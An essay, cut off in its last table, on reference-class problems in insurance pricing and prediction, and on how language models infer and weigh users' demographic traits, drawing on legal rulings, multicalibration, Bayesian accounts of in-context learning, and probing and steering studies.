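μ(*x*) = Σ_d μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* | *x*)

The last factor is a guess at the trait from everything else. Any model that fits the data well will reproduce this guess, even if nobody intended it to. A language model's average over possible authors has the same form, with P(*a* | text) as the guess. Removing "I am a woman" from a message therefore won't stop a model from answering as if a woman had written it, as long as the rest of the message suggests that one did.

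Actuarial standards do little to stop insurers from using proxies. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's draft revision of its 2005 standard, actuaries need a "rational explanation" for using a feature but don't have to show that it causes claims. Under the draft, they should also consider "unintended bias", a term missing from the 2005 version. Work on the revision continued through 2025, according to the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

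### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm and colleagues propose replacing the guess with fixed weights:

*h*(*x*) = Σ_d μ(*x*, *d*) × P*(*d*)

P*(*d*) is the same for everyone, whatever their other features. The simplest choice is the trait's share of the whole portfolio, in which 44.8% are women. A smoker's price then becomes

.241 × .448 + .167 × .552 = .200

The smoker's price falls from .229, when the insurer ignored sex, to .200, and the non-smoker's price rises from .176 to .184. The surcharge for smoking therefore falls from .053 to .016, which is an average of smoking's effects among women and among men.

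The method can also give a permitted feature more weight. If most smokers belonged to the sex that claims less, a price that ignored sex would understate how much smoking adds to claims, and the new price would correct this.

The insurer needs to know people's sex to calculate this price, because it has to estimate μ(*x*, *d*) separately for women and men. Lindholm and colleagues regard this as one of the main practical obstacles, since insurers' records of traits such as ethnicity are often incomplete. An insurer that refuses to collect the trait on principle can't remove its influence this way.

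The method also fails where a feature occurs in only one group. No man has a degree from a girls' college, so there is no male claim rate to average in. The insurer can drop the feature or assume a value for the missing rate, but it can't check the assumption.

The new prices also may not add up to the right total. In the example, they bring in 110.77 against 112 claims. Raising the weight for women from 44.8% to 48.3% closes the gap.

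Women cause 53.6% of the claims in this portfolio. They would pay 47.8% of the total if the insurer ignored sex and 45.7% under the "discrimination-free" price. They would still pay slightly more per head than men, because more of them smoke. The same calculation would help men if the labels were swapped, so "discrimination-free" doesn't mean that the price corrects for past injustice, and Lindholm and colleagues say this too.

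A stricter rule would prevent anyone from inferring a customer's sex from their price class. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) shows that when risk differs between the sexes, insurers can make the mix of women and men only so similar across classes while still charging everyone exactly the price of their own risk. Making the mix more similar than that always makes prices less accurate. If Lindholm's insurer sorts people only by smoking, it can equalise the mix only by merging its two classes and charging everyone .190, whether or not they smoke.

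### Two rulings on classification by sex

Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for a woman. Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, imagines Tom and Jane, who have had identical careers and retire at 65 with $1 million each. Both spend it on a pension for life. Tom gets $6,500 a month and Jane gets $5,000. If both die at 85, he will have received $360,000 more.

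In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer broke the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by taking larger pension contributions from its 2,000 female employees than from its 10,000 male ones. The employer charged women more because they would live a few years longer on average. It was right about women as a class, but the Act protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had paid extra for years of pension they never received. The ruling applied to employers, and the Court left them free to give each retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, where a woman could still get a smaller pension than a man.

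European law went further. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women in insurance. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' case summary *CJEU* (2011) explains that Article 5(2) of the directive let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. Two individuals and a consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged the Belgian law that used this exception. The Inner Temple Library's *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) records that the EU's Court of Justice declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012 because it allowed unequal treatment with no time limit.

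Under both rulings, as in Bolinger's argument about Franklin, even accurate statistics about a group are not enough to justify some ways of treating its members. The rulings also leave the problem of proxies unsolved. Lindholm and colleagues mention a 2012 actuarial paper by Guillén, which suggested that insurers affected by the European rules could instead use features closely correlated with sex.

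Many actuaries object to such bans, mainly because of adverse selection. Suppose both of Hardy's pensions exactly cover their costs. With equal numbers of women and men, a provider that had to offer everyone the same pension could afford about $5,650 a month, which is a good offer for Jane but a poor one for Tom. If half the men decided to keep their money, the provider could afford only about $5,400, and more men would have reason to do the same.

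Another objection is that men would subsidise women, when many people think it fair for each person to pay their own expected cost. Prices also become less accurate when the insurer gives up useful information. And an insurer that simply blends the life tables for women and men may collect the wrong total, as Lindholm and colleagues note in discussing earlier work on pensions.

Adverse selection is the strongest of these objections, but it depends on people being able to leave, so it is much weaker when membership is compulsory. It barely applies to a chat assistant, which has no common fund. If an assistant ignores the nurse's sex, no other user pays more. The objection about accuracy still applies, because ignoring a group can mean worse medical advice for the people the rule is meant to protect.

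### When two models disagree

Insurers and hospitals now often use models that combine hundreds of features and have no visible list of classes. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that these models still group similar people together, but do so automatically. Equally accurate deep neural networks often give the same person quite different predictions, so Roth and Tolbert reject the philosopher Buchholz's suggestion that such networks may escape the reference class problem.

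Their own argument begins with what anyone can check. A model *f* gives each person *e* a probability *f*(*e*) of some outcome, such as going back into hospital within twelve weeks. One patient either goes back or doesn't, so a single case can't show that 30% was the wrong figure. A class of patients can. The model is consistent with a class S, to within a tolerance ε, if

| average of *f*(*e*) in S − share of S with the outcome | ≤ ε

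A model is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is consistent with all of them at once. The classes may overlap in any way. At Alfred's rodeo, a model's predictions would have to average within ε of .1 over the Scouts and of .33 over the Canadians, but the model wouldn't have to choose between the two classes.

Building a multicalibrated model is fairly simple. If its predictions for some class average 20% and the true share is 30%, the developer raises every prediction in that class by ten percentage points. This lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predictions and what happened. The score falls by the square of the correction times the share of people in the class. Correcting one class may make the predictions for another less accurate on average, so the developer repeats the procedure, but it must eventually stop because the score can't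 fall below zero.

Salmon required reference classes to be homogeneous, whereas multicalibration only requires predictions to be calibrated on a chosen list of classes, each large enough to measure. Two models can therefore pass every check on the list and still give different predictions for the same person.

In the earlier example, a treatment helps 80% of young men and old women but only 20% of everyone else. Model A predicts 50% for everyone, while Model B predicts 80% for young men and old women and 20% for everyone else. Both models' average predictions are correct for men, women, young people and old people, because the treatment helps half of each class. Yet their predictions differ by 30 percentage points for every patient.

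The missing class consists of the patients for whom B's prediction is higher than A's, which are the young men and the old women. In this class, A's predictions average 50% and B's average 80%. The treatment helped 80% of these patients, so A was wrong. If it had helped 20%, both would have been wrong, B by more. If it had helped 65%, each would have been wrong by 15 points. Because the two averages are 30 points apart, at least one must be wrong by 15 points or more, whatever the true rate is.

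Patients for whom B's prediction is lower than A's have to go in a separate class. If all the patients were in one class, the differences would cancel and both averages would be 50%. Correcting A in both classes lowers its Brier score from .25 to .16, the same as B's, and their predictions then agree.

Roth and Tolbert take this "Reconcile" procedure from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). It repeats the step until the models differ by more than ε for at most a share ε of people. For two fairly good models and an ε of .05, it needs on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 people with known outcomes, leaving aside constant factors. The number of people needed doesn't grow with the number of features, which is a large advantage over narrowing the class. Both models also become more accurate, or at least no less accurate, so their owners have a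 reason to accept the result.

### What agreement doesn't settle

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes individual probabilities as unknowable but "falsifiable", though they can be falsified only across a group of people. Suppose two models agree about everyone at the rodeo except Alfred, and one puts the chance that he didn't pay at .1 while the other puts it at .33. Because the class on which they disagree contains only Alfred, his single outcome can't show which estimate was better, a limit that Roth and Tolbert accept.

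The guarantee is also weaker for small groups than for large ones. With an ε of .05, two reconciled models may still disagree widely about one person in twenty. A group that makes up 2% of patients could be entirely among those people, and nothing in the theorem would reveal it. To find out, someone would have to add that group to the list of classes and collect enough records to check it.

Consistency can also conflict with the discrimination-free price. In Lindholm's portfolio, that price is .200 for smokers, whose actual rate is .229, so it is inconsistent for smokers by design. Trying to make prices consistent for women and for men without using sex gives a worse result. If an insurer sets one price for smokers and another for non-smokers, it can get both averages right only by charging smokers .305, which is more than smokers of either sex cost. Smoking would then be serving as a stand-in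 for sex. A developer who wants an assistant's answers to be equally accurate for every group, and also to ignore which group a user belongs to, may be asking for two things that no model can provide together.

All of these methods need observed outcomes. An insurer eventually learns who made a claim, and a hospital can count who came back. A chatbot usually gets no such data. If it tells the nurse that she can wait until morning, she may close the chat and never report whether she had a virus or a heart attack. Some users return and say what happened, but those who fell seriously ill may be the least likely to. For the choice between clinical and plain terms, it isn't obvious which outcome to measure. Developers can count how often users approve of a reply, but correcting a model against that record makes it better calibrated about what people like to hear.

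## How a language model can weigh several groups at once

Unlike an insurer, a language model never has to settle on one class. It can treat each group as a possibility and let the likelier groups count for more. The sum over possible authors that described text prediction works for groups of users too. If the groups *g* don't overlap and together cover everyone, then

p(answer | text) = Σ_g p(*g* | text) × p(answer | *g*, text)

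Each group contributes its weight multiplied by the chance of a particular answer if the user belongs to that group. On this account, choosing a reference class means setting the weights, and picking a single class is the extreme case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Suppose the retired nurse asks "Does it want a doctor?" and a model would say yes to 80% of people over seventy and to 50% of younger adults. If she mentions her pension, the older group might get a weight of .9:

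.9 × .8 + .1 × .5 = .77

An old-fashioned turn of phrase is a weaker cue. If it gives the older group a weight of only .6, the chance of a yes is

.6 × .8 + .4 × .5 = .68

A model that simply picked the likelier group would say yes 80% of the time in both cases.

The formula mixes the probabilities of the replies, so in any one run the nurse still gets a yes or a no. If the model always gives its most probable answer, she gets a yes with either cue, and her answer doesn't show that the weights differed. The formula also describes only prediction, while good advice depends on how harmful each mistake would be. A missed heart attack is so much worse than a wasted appointment that even a small weight on the older group may justify sending her to a doctor.

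Real groups overlap, so the formula needs separate types for old nurses, young nurses, old people who never nursed and so on, and the number of types doubles with every yes-or-no trait. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), which designs a system for questioning new users, avoids this by using a small set of hidden types, each a bundle of preferences that tend to go together. When a user reveals one preference, the system reweights the types and updates its predictions for every other preference. The system then needs fewer questions if the preferences are linked. The same step would also let a fact about someone's hobby change a guess about their politics.

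### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The idea that language models do something like this came from attempts to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that models gain this ability from pre-training on coherent documents. Each document keeps to one hidden "concept", so a network has to infer the concept from the earlier parts to predict the later parts well. It can then treat the examples in a prompt as the opening of such a document. Small networks they trained on artificial text did learn from examples in this way.

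Their proof concerns an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes that are different enough to tell apart, as the philosophy paper *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out. It doesn't guarantee that a model in everyday use treats an arbitrary message the same way.

In Andreas's account, the hidden variable is the writer. His imaginary encyclopedia, with equal numbers of A-type, B-type and O-type authors, shows how the weights should change. Suppose again that the two sets of beliefs are equal in size and don't overlap. If an article opens with a statement from A's set, the author can't be a B, and an A is twice as likely as an O to have written it, so A's weight becomes two thirds and O's becomes one third. After five such statements, A's weight is 97%.

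For a less artificial case, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, predicting this with 92% accuracy. When the experimenters fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Liking a product is a much simpler property than being a nurse, but here too the network inferred a property of the writer and used it to generate text.

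### Do the weights obey the rules of probability?

If a model averages over groups, its own output should not, on average, change its predictions about the user. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In the example with a weight of .6, suppose the model answers the question and then answers it again with its first answer in the context. A first yes raises the older group's weight to .71, because yes is more common in that group, and a first no lowers it to .375. The chance of a second yes is then .71 after a yes and .61 after a no. Weighted by how likely each first answer is, these average to .68, the same as the chance of a yes the first time.

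Falck, Wang and Holmes tested for it in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, 2024). The models passed when they generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions and found the opposite pattern. As Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question repeatedly, its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The researchers acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Most users also see only one answer, so they never reach the point where the probabilities settle.

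The order of the evidence also affects a model's answer, though it shouldn't. In a simulated trial described in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when prompted to update as a Bayesian would. A user who mentions her nursing career before her village might therefore get a different answer from one who mentions the village first.

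*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude to judge individuals from what is typical of their group, then told the models who had performed an operation. Both moved their estimates in the right direction, but the order of the questions made a large difference, especially for Claude. In one order, all 210 final estimates were exactly 1, while in another the median was .95. An estimate of exactly 1 puts all the weight on a single class, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can lower it.

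Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a model follows the formula. The formula is still a useful hypothesis because experimenters can test its prediction without looking inside the model.

### What a weaker cue cannot do

The nurse can be compared with a user who seems younger. The model might give the older group a weight of 0.1 if this user mentions school exams, and 0.4 if the user uses a bit of youthful slang.

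| Cues | Yes to the older-seeming user | Yes to the younger-seeming user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (weights .9 and .1) | .77 | .53 | .24 |
| Weak (weights .6 and .4) | .68 | .62 | .06 |

The gap is the difference between the two weights multiplied by the difference between the two groups' answers. It is .8 × .3 for the strong cues and .2 × .3 for the weak ones. If cues affect the model's answer only by changing the weights on the groups, the .3 stays the same for every cue. A weaker cue can shrink the gap but can't reverse it unless the cue points to the wrong group. So if a model answers yes more often to people who state that they are old, but less often to people who only sound old, something other than the weights on these two groups must have changed.

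The cue may affect the answer directly. Heavy dialect may make a question harder to interpret, whoever wrote it, and a stated age may trigger caution that the model learned in post-training.

The cue can also suggest a third group. Suppose a model recommends a certain handbook to 80% of nurses, 50% of people caring for a relative and 20% of doctors. If a user says she is a nurse, the model might assign weights of 0.9 to nurse and 0.1 to carer, which gives a 77% chance of recommending the handbook. If she uses medical jargon but doesn't state her job, the weights might be 0.3 for nurse, 0.2 for carer and 0.5 for doctor, which gives 44%. That is below the rate for carers, even though the user is a nurse and the model weighed the groups correctly.

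The rule also applies only to one question at a time. Suppose the older group's chance of a yes is .3 higher than the younger group's on one question and .2 lower on another. Cues that separate the weights by .8 on both questions give gaps of +.24 and −.16, an average of +.04. Dialect might separate the weights by only .2 on the first question and by .6 on the second, where the user writes more. The gaps are then +.06 and −.12, so the average changes sign, to −.03, although neither gap does. If an experiment reports only averages over many questions, readers can't tell this from a real violation of the rule.

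Small gaps also take many runs to measure. With thirty runs for each user, a true gap of .06 would appear in the wrong direction about one time in four. Reducing that error rate to one in forty takes nearly 500 runs for each user.

### A causal definition of implicit personalization

Jin and colleagues count a model as personalizing its response *Y* if there are two values of the user's background *B* for which

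P(*Y* | do(*B* = b₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = b₁))

Here "do" means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. In the worked example, this would mean setting one group's weight to 1, so the definition compares .8 with .5.

Rewriting a question in another group's style only partly shifts the weight a model gives to each group. The two versions of the question might yield .68 and .62, a gap of .06 when the true effect is .3. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not infer the background they intended, and that their method then underestimates the effect. A null result is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't personalize.

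The method was tried on three kinds of question. All seven models gave different answers to British and American versions of 1,650 questions. The average similarity between the answers was .83 to .85 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same question would be.

For the next test, GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts in African American English and in the style of someone learning English, and an automatic marker scored the essays that seven models wrote in reply. Jin and colleagues report a disparity only for Alpaca, a small early model. Six of the seven models meet their stated threshold, a p-value below .017 for any pair of styles, but the differences for the five besides Alpaca were much smaller and didn't consistently favour one style. The learner's version was close to caricature, with phrases such as "Peopls are never satisfy",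 so a model may have responded to the errors rather than to a guess about who made them.

The last test put a statement of belief, such as that the earth is flat, before a question on another subject, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4's accuracy was 89% when the stated belief was true and about seven points lower when it was false. The formula predicts this drop if a false belief puts weight on a group of people who hold many false beliefs and the model then writes what suits that group.

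Since personalization helps in some cases and harms in others, Jin and colleagues propose three questions for deciding when it is acceptable:

- Does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period?
- Does using this feature of the user break a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination?
- Would people accept the practice after discussing it, and have users been told and asked for consent?

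Jin and colleagues consider a model misaligned if it personalizes when it shouldn't or fails to when it should. Using the nurse's age to judge urgency would probably benefit her, but nobody has told her that the model does this. The answers to the questions then support different decisions. Jin and colleagues give no rule for ranking the questions and advise only that each application be discussed separately.

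### Learning about one user over several rounds

A good assistant should adjust the weight it gives each group as evidence about the user comes in, just as an insurer gives more weight to a longer record. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models do this, using a simulated customer who chooses flights.

In each of five rounds, the model received three flight options that differed in departure time, length, number of stops and price. It recommended one and was then told which the customer preferred. A customer could have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference, which made 624 possible customers. The ideal Bayesian assistant began with equal weight on all 624 and reduced the weight of those who would have chosen a different flight.

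| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian | 58% | 81% |

Most models barely improved after the first round. Giving the smaller models thirty rounds or telling them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

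With 500 real people as customers, the untrained models did well from the start but still didn't learn. Qiu and colleagues think this is because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the models as often assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that assumes the same default user every time will seem to personalize well as long as most users resemble that default, but it will fail a traveller who would pay more to avoid changing planes.

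Qiu and colleagues then trained small models to copy the ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose to 57% after one round with a customer and 76% after five. Training it on the customers' true choices gave only 50% and 61%, probably because those choices depend on preferences the model can't yet infer, whereas the Bayesian assistant's recommendations are sensible guesses from the evidence so far, even when they are wrong. The Bayesian training also improved recommendations for hotels and real shopping products, which the models had not seen in training.

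This kind of transfer isn't guaranteed. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write down a Bayesian's estimates of a user's tastes before recommending a film. The model beat the best language-model result reported on that benchmark, but the skill didn't carry over to a new type of task.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined Qiu's trained models. The model trained on the Bayesian's guesses agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the model trained on true choices agreed 69%. The researchers used linear probes to read what each model had inferred about the customer, and calculated the best recommendation from that. These calculated recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 86% and 78% of the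 time. The model trained on true choices had therefore inferred more about the customer than it used in its answers.

### What newer models do

Qiu's untrained models are now old, and models that reason at length before answering do much better on problems with explicit probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, giving them every probability they needed. Without reasoning, the models' estimates soon strayed far from the correct values, but with it, recent open models such as Gemma 4 calculated them almost exactly. Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, also found that reasoning greatly improves how models combine evidence, though it improves their choice of what evidence to gather much less.

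But users don't supply a table of probabilities, so an assistant has to estimate how often nurses write in dialect or play down their symptoms, and correct arithmetic won't fix a bad estimate. The estimates may also be inconsistent from one chat to the next. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the probabilities usually broke basic rules, for example by adding up to more than 1. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke these rules in only 10% of cases.

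Newer models still have trouble when the evidence about a user is indirect. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of chats with users whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. One user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, after which she wanted direct advice but never said so. Models had to choose which of five replies suited her now, and one of the wrong replies suited her old preference. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies.

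Scores are low partly because the test kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. Average accuracy was less than three points higher on preferences that had never changed than on those that had. But GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored just 27% and 58% on 200 questions about changed preferences, even when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points.

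Sticking with the old preference can be reasonable. In a survey that accompanied HorizonBench, only 17.5% of real life events greatly changed several of a person's related preferences, so a Bayesian who heard only about the promotion might well predict no change. That doesn't justify the models' errors, because later chats often revealed the new preference. In two of the three sets of simulated histories, the models were less accurate when the new preference appeared more often than the old one.

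## What models infer about their users

Weighing several groups at once helps only if a model can infer which groups a user probably belongs to. Researchers test this either by asking a model to guess a writer's traits or by looking for those traits in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### Guessing from text alone

In 2023, Staab and colleagues had several models guess personal traits from Reddit posts and compared them with human investigators. Larger models did better. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) describes that work and reports a similar test, in which GPT-3.5 read about 300 words from each of about 300 dating profiles written in 2012. Its guesses were checked against what the writers had said about themselves. The last column of the table shows how accurate guesses would have been if based only on how common each group was.

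| Trait | GPT-3.5 correct | Group sizes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
| College education | 79% | 56% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% |

The model didn't need explicit cues. Excluding profiles with words that revealed the author's gender lowered its accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%. On school essays about set topics, its accuracy was still 80%.

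The model would have guessed sexuality more accurately if it had ignored the essays and called everyone straight. If 93% of the writers were straight, at least 26% of the sample were straight people the model labelled gay or bisexual. It gave too little weight to the high proportion of straight people, so most of its errors were about straight writers.

GPT-3.5's probabilities were too extreme. For age, they were slightly worse than predictions based only on group sizes, with a Brier score of .53 against .50 (on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better). Rescaling them to match the observed frequencies cut the score to .31 but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The original probabilities therefore contained real information about age but overstated its strength.

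GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and people reveal more about themselves in a dating profile than in a question about credit card debt. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM, a collection of real chats whose participants had also filled in a survey. When asked for the user's gender, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was right 56% of the time.

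### Reading a trait from the activations

Asking is an unreliable test, because a model may decline to state a guess that it nevertheless uses. The usual alternative is a linear probe. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama 2 Chat 13B. This is an open model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and inspect its activations. They took four steps:

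1. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote 13,900 conversations in which the user played an assigned role, such as a man or an older adult.
2. After the user's last message, the researchers added "I think the gender of this user is", as if the assistant had begun to write it. They recorded the activations at the last word, which come to 5,120 numbers at each layer of the network.
3. For each group, they fitted a weight to every one of those numbers, so that the weighted total was high for users in the group and low for the rest.
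4. They tried the probe on the fifth of the conversations they had held back.

With *h* for the activations and *w* for the weights, the probe calculates

P(group) = σ(*w* · *h*)

where σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The best probes were right about 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them:

*h*′ = *h* + *N* × *v*

Here *v* is a direction that stands for a group, and *N* sets how strongly the model is steered. Chen and colleagues took *v* from a probe's weights, set *N* to 8 and added the result at ten layers while the model wrote its reply. For each trait, they asked thirty questions, such as how to style hair for a formal event, and steered the model towards two contrasting groups in turn. GPT-4 then matched the two replies to the correct groups in 93 to 100% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

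Chen and colleagues steered the model best with directions from a second set of probes, which they trained at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. The first set was better at reading the model's inferences about the user, but steering with its directions succeeded in only 80 to 93% of cases.

Steering could change the facts in an answer as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights before steering. After it was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it told the user there were no direct flights.

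### A dashboard for the user model

Chen and colleagues then used the probes in a chat window, with a side panel that showed the model's current reading of each trait as a percentage. Users could correct a reading and have the answer rewritten. This restored the ability Grundy's users had in 1979 to find out what the system had assumed and object to it.

Nineteen people tried it while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education matched what participants said about themselves 78% of the time. Over all turns, they matched 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. Most of the nineteen were students or researchers, so the figures may not hold for other people.

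Eight participants were surprised that the model had inferred anything about them, or that its inferences were so accurate. Five found the inferences uncomfortable to see and seven worried about privacy, but as a group they rated their wish to see the panel at 6.1 out of 7. One man who had never mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had inferred he was a woman. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

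Correcting the model might also be unpleasant. As one participant pointed out, a poor user would have to mark themselves as poor. The retired nurse might not enjoy moving a slider to "older adult" either, though she might gladly correct one that showed her education as low.

### When topics compete with a stated identity

Language models wrote Chen's training conversations and were instructed to make each user's traits show. The users revealed their gender partly through stereotyped interests, so the probes may have learned the stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated stereotyped cues from explicit statements of identity. They assembled 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

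Each conversation began with a greeting that either stated the user's group or did not reveal it. In six further rounds, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. A template such as "I often eat ___, it's my favorite food" was filled with either a neutral item, like bread, or one that earlier research had linked to a group, like miso soup. The researchers trained their probes only on the greetings, with "no information" as one possible output. An output of "Asian" therefore means that the model's activations resembled those that occurred after a user said they were Asian.

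When users stated their group and kept to neutral topics, the models mostly retained that information. After six rounds, probe readings were still over 90% correct for Llama, but had fallen to 67% for age in OLMo.

When users stated nothing about themselves, the topic of conversation had a large effect on what the models inferred. Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those about stereotypically Asian things. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when users asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers, for any group. A less direct request could reveal the guess. When asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

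Stereotyped topics sometimes overrode what users had said about themselves. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which someone stated one gender and then raised topics associated with another. The effect was stronger in Gemma, whose probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for white and non-binary users and for anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests.

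Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer the models back to the stated identity. When no identity was stated and they steered the models towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to indirect questions. Replacing a guess seems to be easier than removing it.

### What credibility theory would advise

Gemma's 98.8% is less damning than it looks. It is the share of conversations in which "Asian" was the probe's top reading, not how sure Gemma was. Suppose one user in twelve is Asian and each of the six topics is one and a half times as common among Asian users as among others. If the topics were independent, a Bayesian would conclude in every conversation that the user was slightly more likely to be Asian than not.

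But tastes are correlated. Someone who likes miso soup is more likely to like green tea, whatever their ancestry, so six such topics are weaker evidence of ancestry than six independent ones. Real users also rarely bring up six stereotyped topics in a row without mentioning anything that points the other way.

Overriding a stated gender is much harder to excuse. If one in a thousand statements of "I am a man" is false, six independent topics would each have to be more than three times as common among women as among men to outweigh it. Some hobbies may be that lopsided, but the user would have to mention six that don't cluster together.

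An actuary would also handle the conflict differently. In the credibility formula, a person's own record changes the estimate within their class but never moves them to another class. If a nurse makes an unusual number of claims, her insurer raises her premium but still classes her as a nurse. A man's questions about clothing design are good evidence that he likes clothing design, so an assistant should move its estimate of his tastes away from the average for men and towards his own record. It still has no reason to treat him as a woman when he later asks about chest pain.

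Putting a user in the wrong class can do more practical harm than misjudging one of their tastes, because a wrong guess about gender, for example, can affect every answer in which gender matters rather than a single recommendation.

### The default user

A template fixes what a user reveals. To find out what models infer when nobody has planted a cue, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 58,000 conversations for *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They call these conversations natural, but only about 27,000 were ordinary chats, and the rest were adversarial prompts from a safety dataset.

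After each conversation, Holmov and colleagues asked the same model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B or OLMo 3 7B) multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered five social attributes, such as gender, continent and income, and eight attributes concerning how the person was dealing with the assistant, such as emotional state and trust in AI. They averaged over several wordings and orders of the options to get a probability for each answer. They treat these probabilities as the model's beliefs, whether or not they are true of the user.

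They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model, which saw the questions but not the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the copy gave nearly the same answers as the original. The copy had no other source of information about the user, so the 128 numbers had to contain what the model had inferred.

These sets of numbers were very similar across users, and only about 20% of their content was specific to the person. Their average describes the default user, who in all three models was a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and benign intentions. Only the inference of benign intentions had high confidence, at .98. What a model infers about a user's intent also affects how often it refuses requests.

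Holmov and colleagues think their collection of chats probably shaped this default. A model's average beliefs about users in other conversations may also differ from what it assumes about a new user who has said almost nothing. A consistent Bayesian's beliefs, averaged over many users, would equal its starting assumption, but only if those users were the mix it had expected.

Other measurements give different defaults. Choi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 tends to assume the user's country is the United States when a question depends on it. When they asked it for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. In Neplenbroek's neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying the user as a child, whereas *Personalization Without Stereotyping* found adult-style answers to text prompts. A model's default user seems to depend on what someone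 asks it to do, so "European man" is best treated as the result of one method.

### Explicit cues and natural conversation

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes in the older way, on explicit cues. They put a statement such as "I don't have much money" in front of each of 100 everyday tasks. The table compares these probes with ones trained on the natural conversations. The score, macro-F1, counts both false alarms and missed cases and weights rare and common groups equally. A perfect probe would score 1, and guessing scores about .34.

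| Probe trained on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | .98–.99 | .39–.43 |
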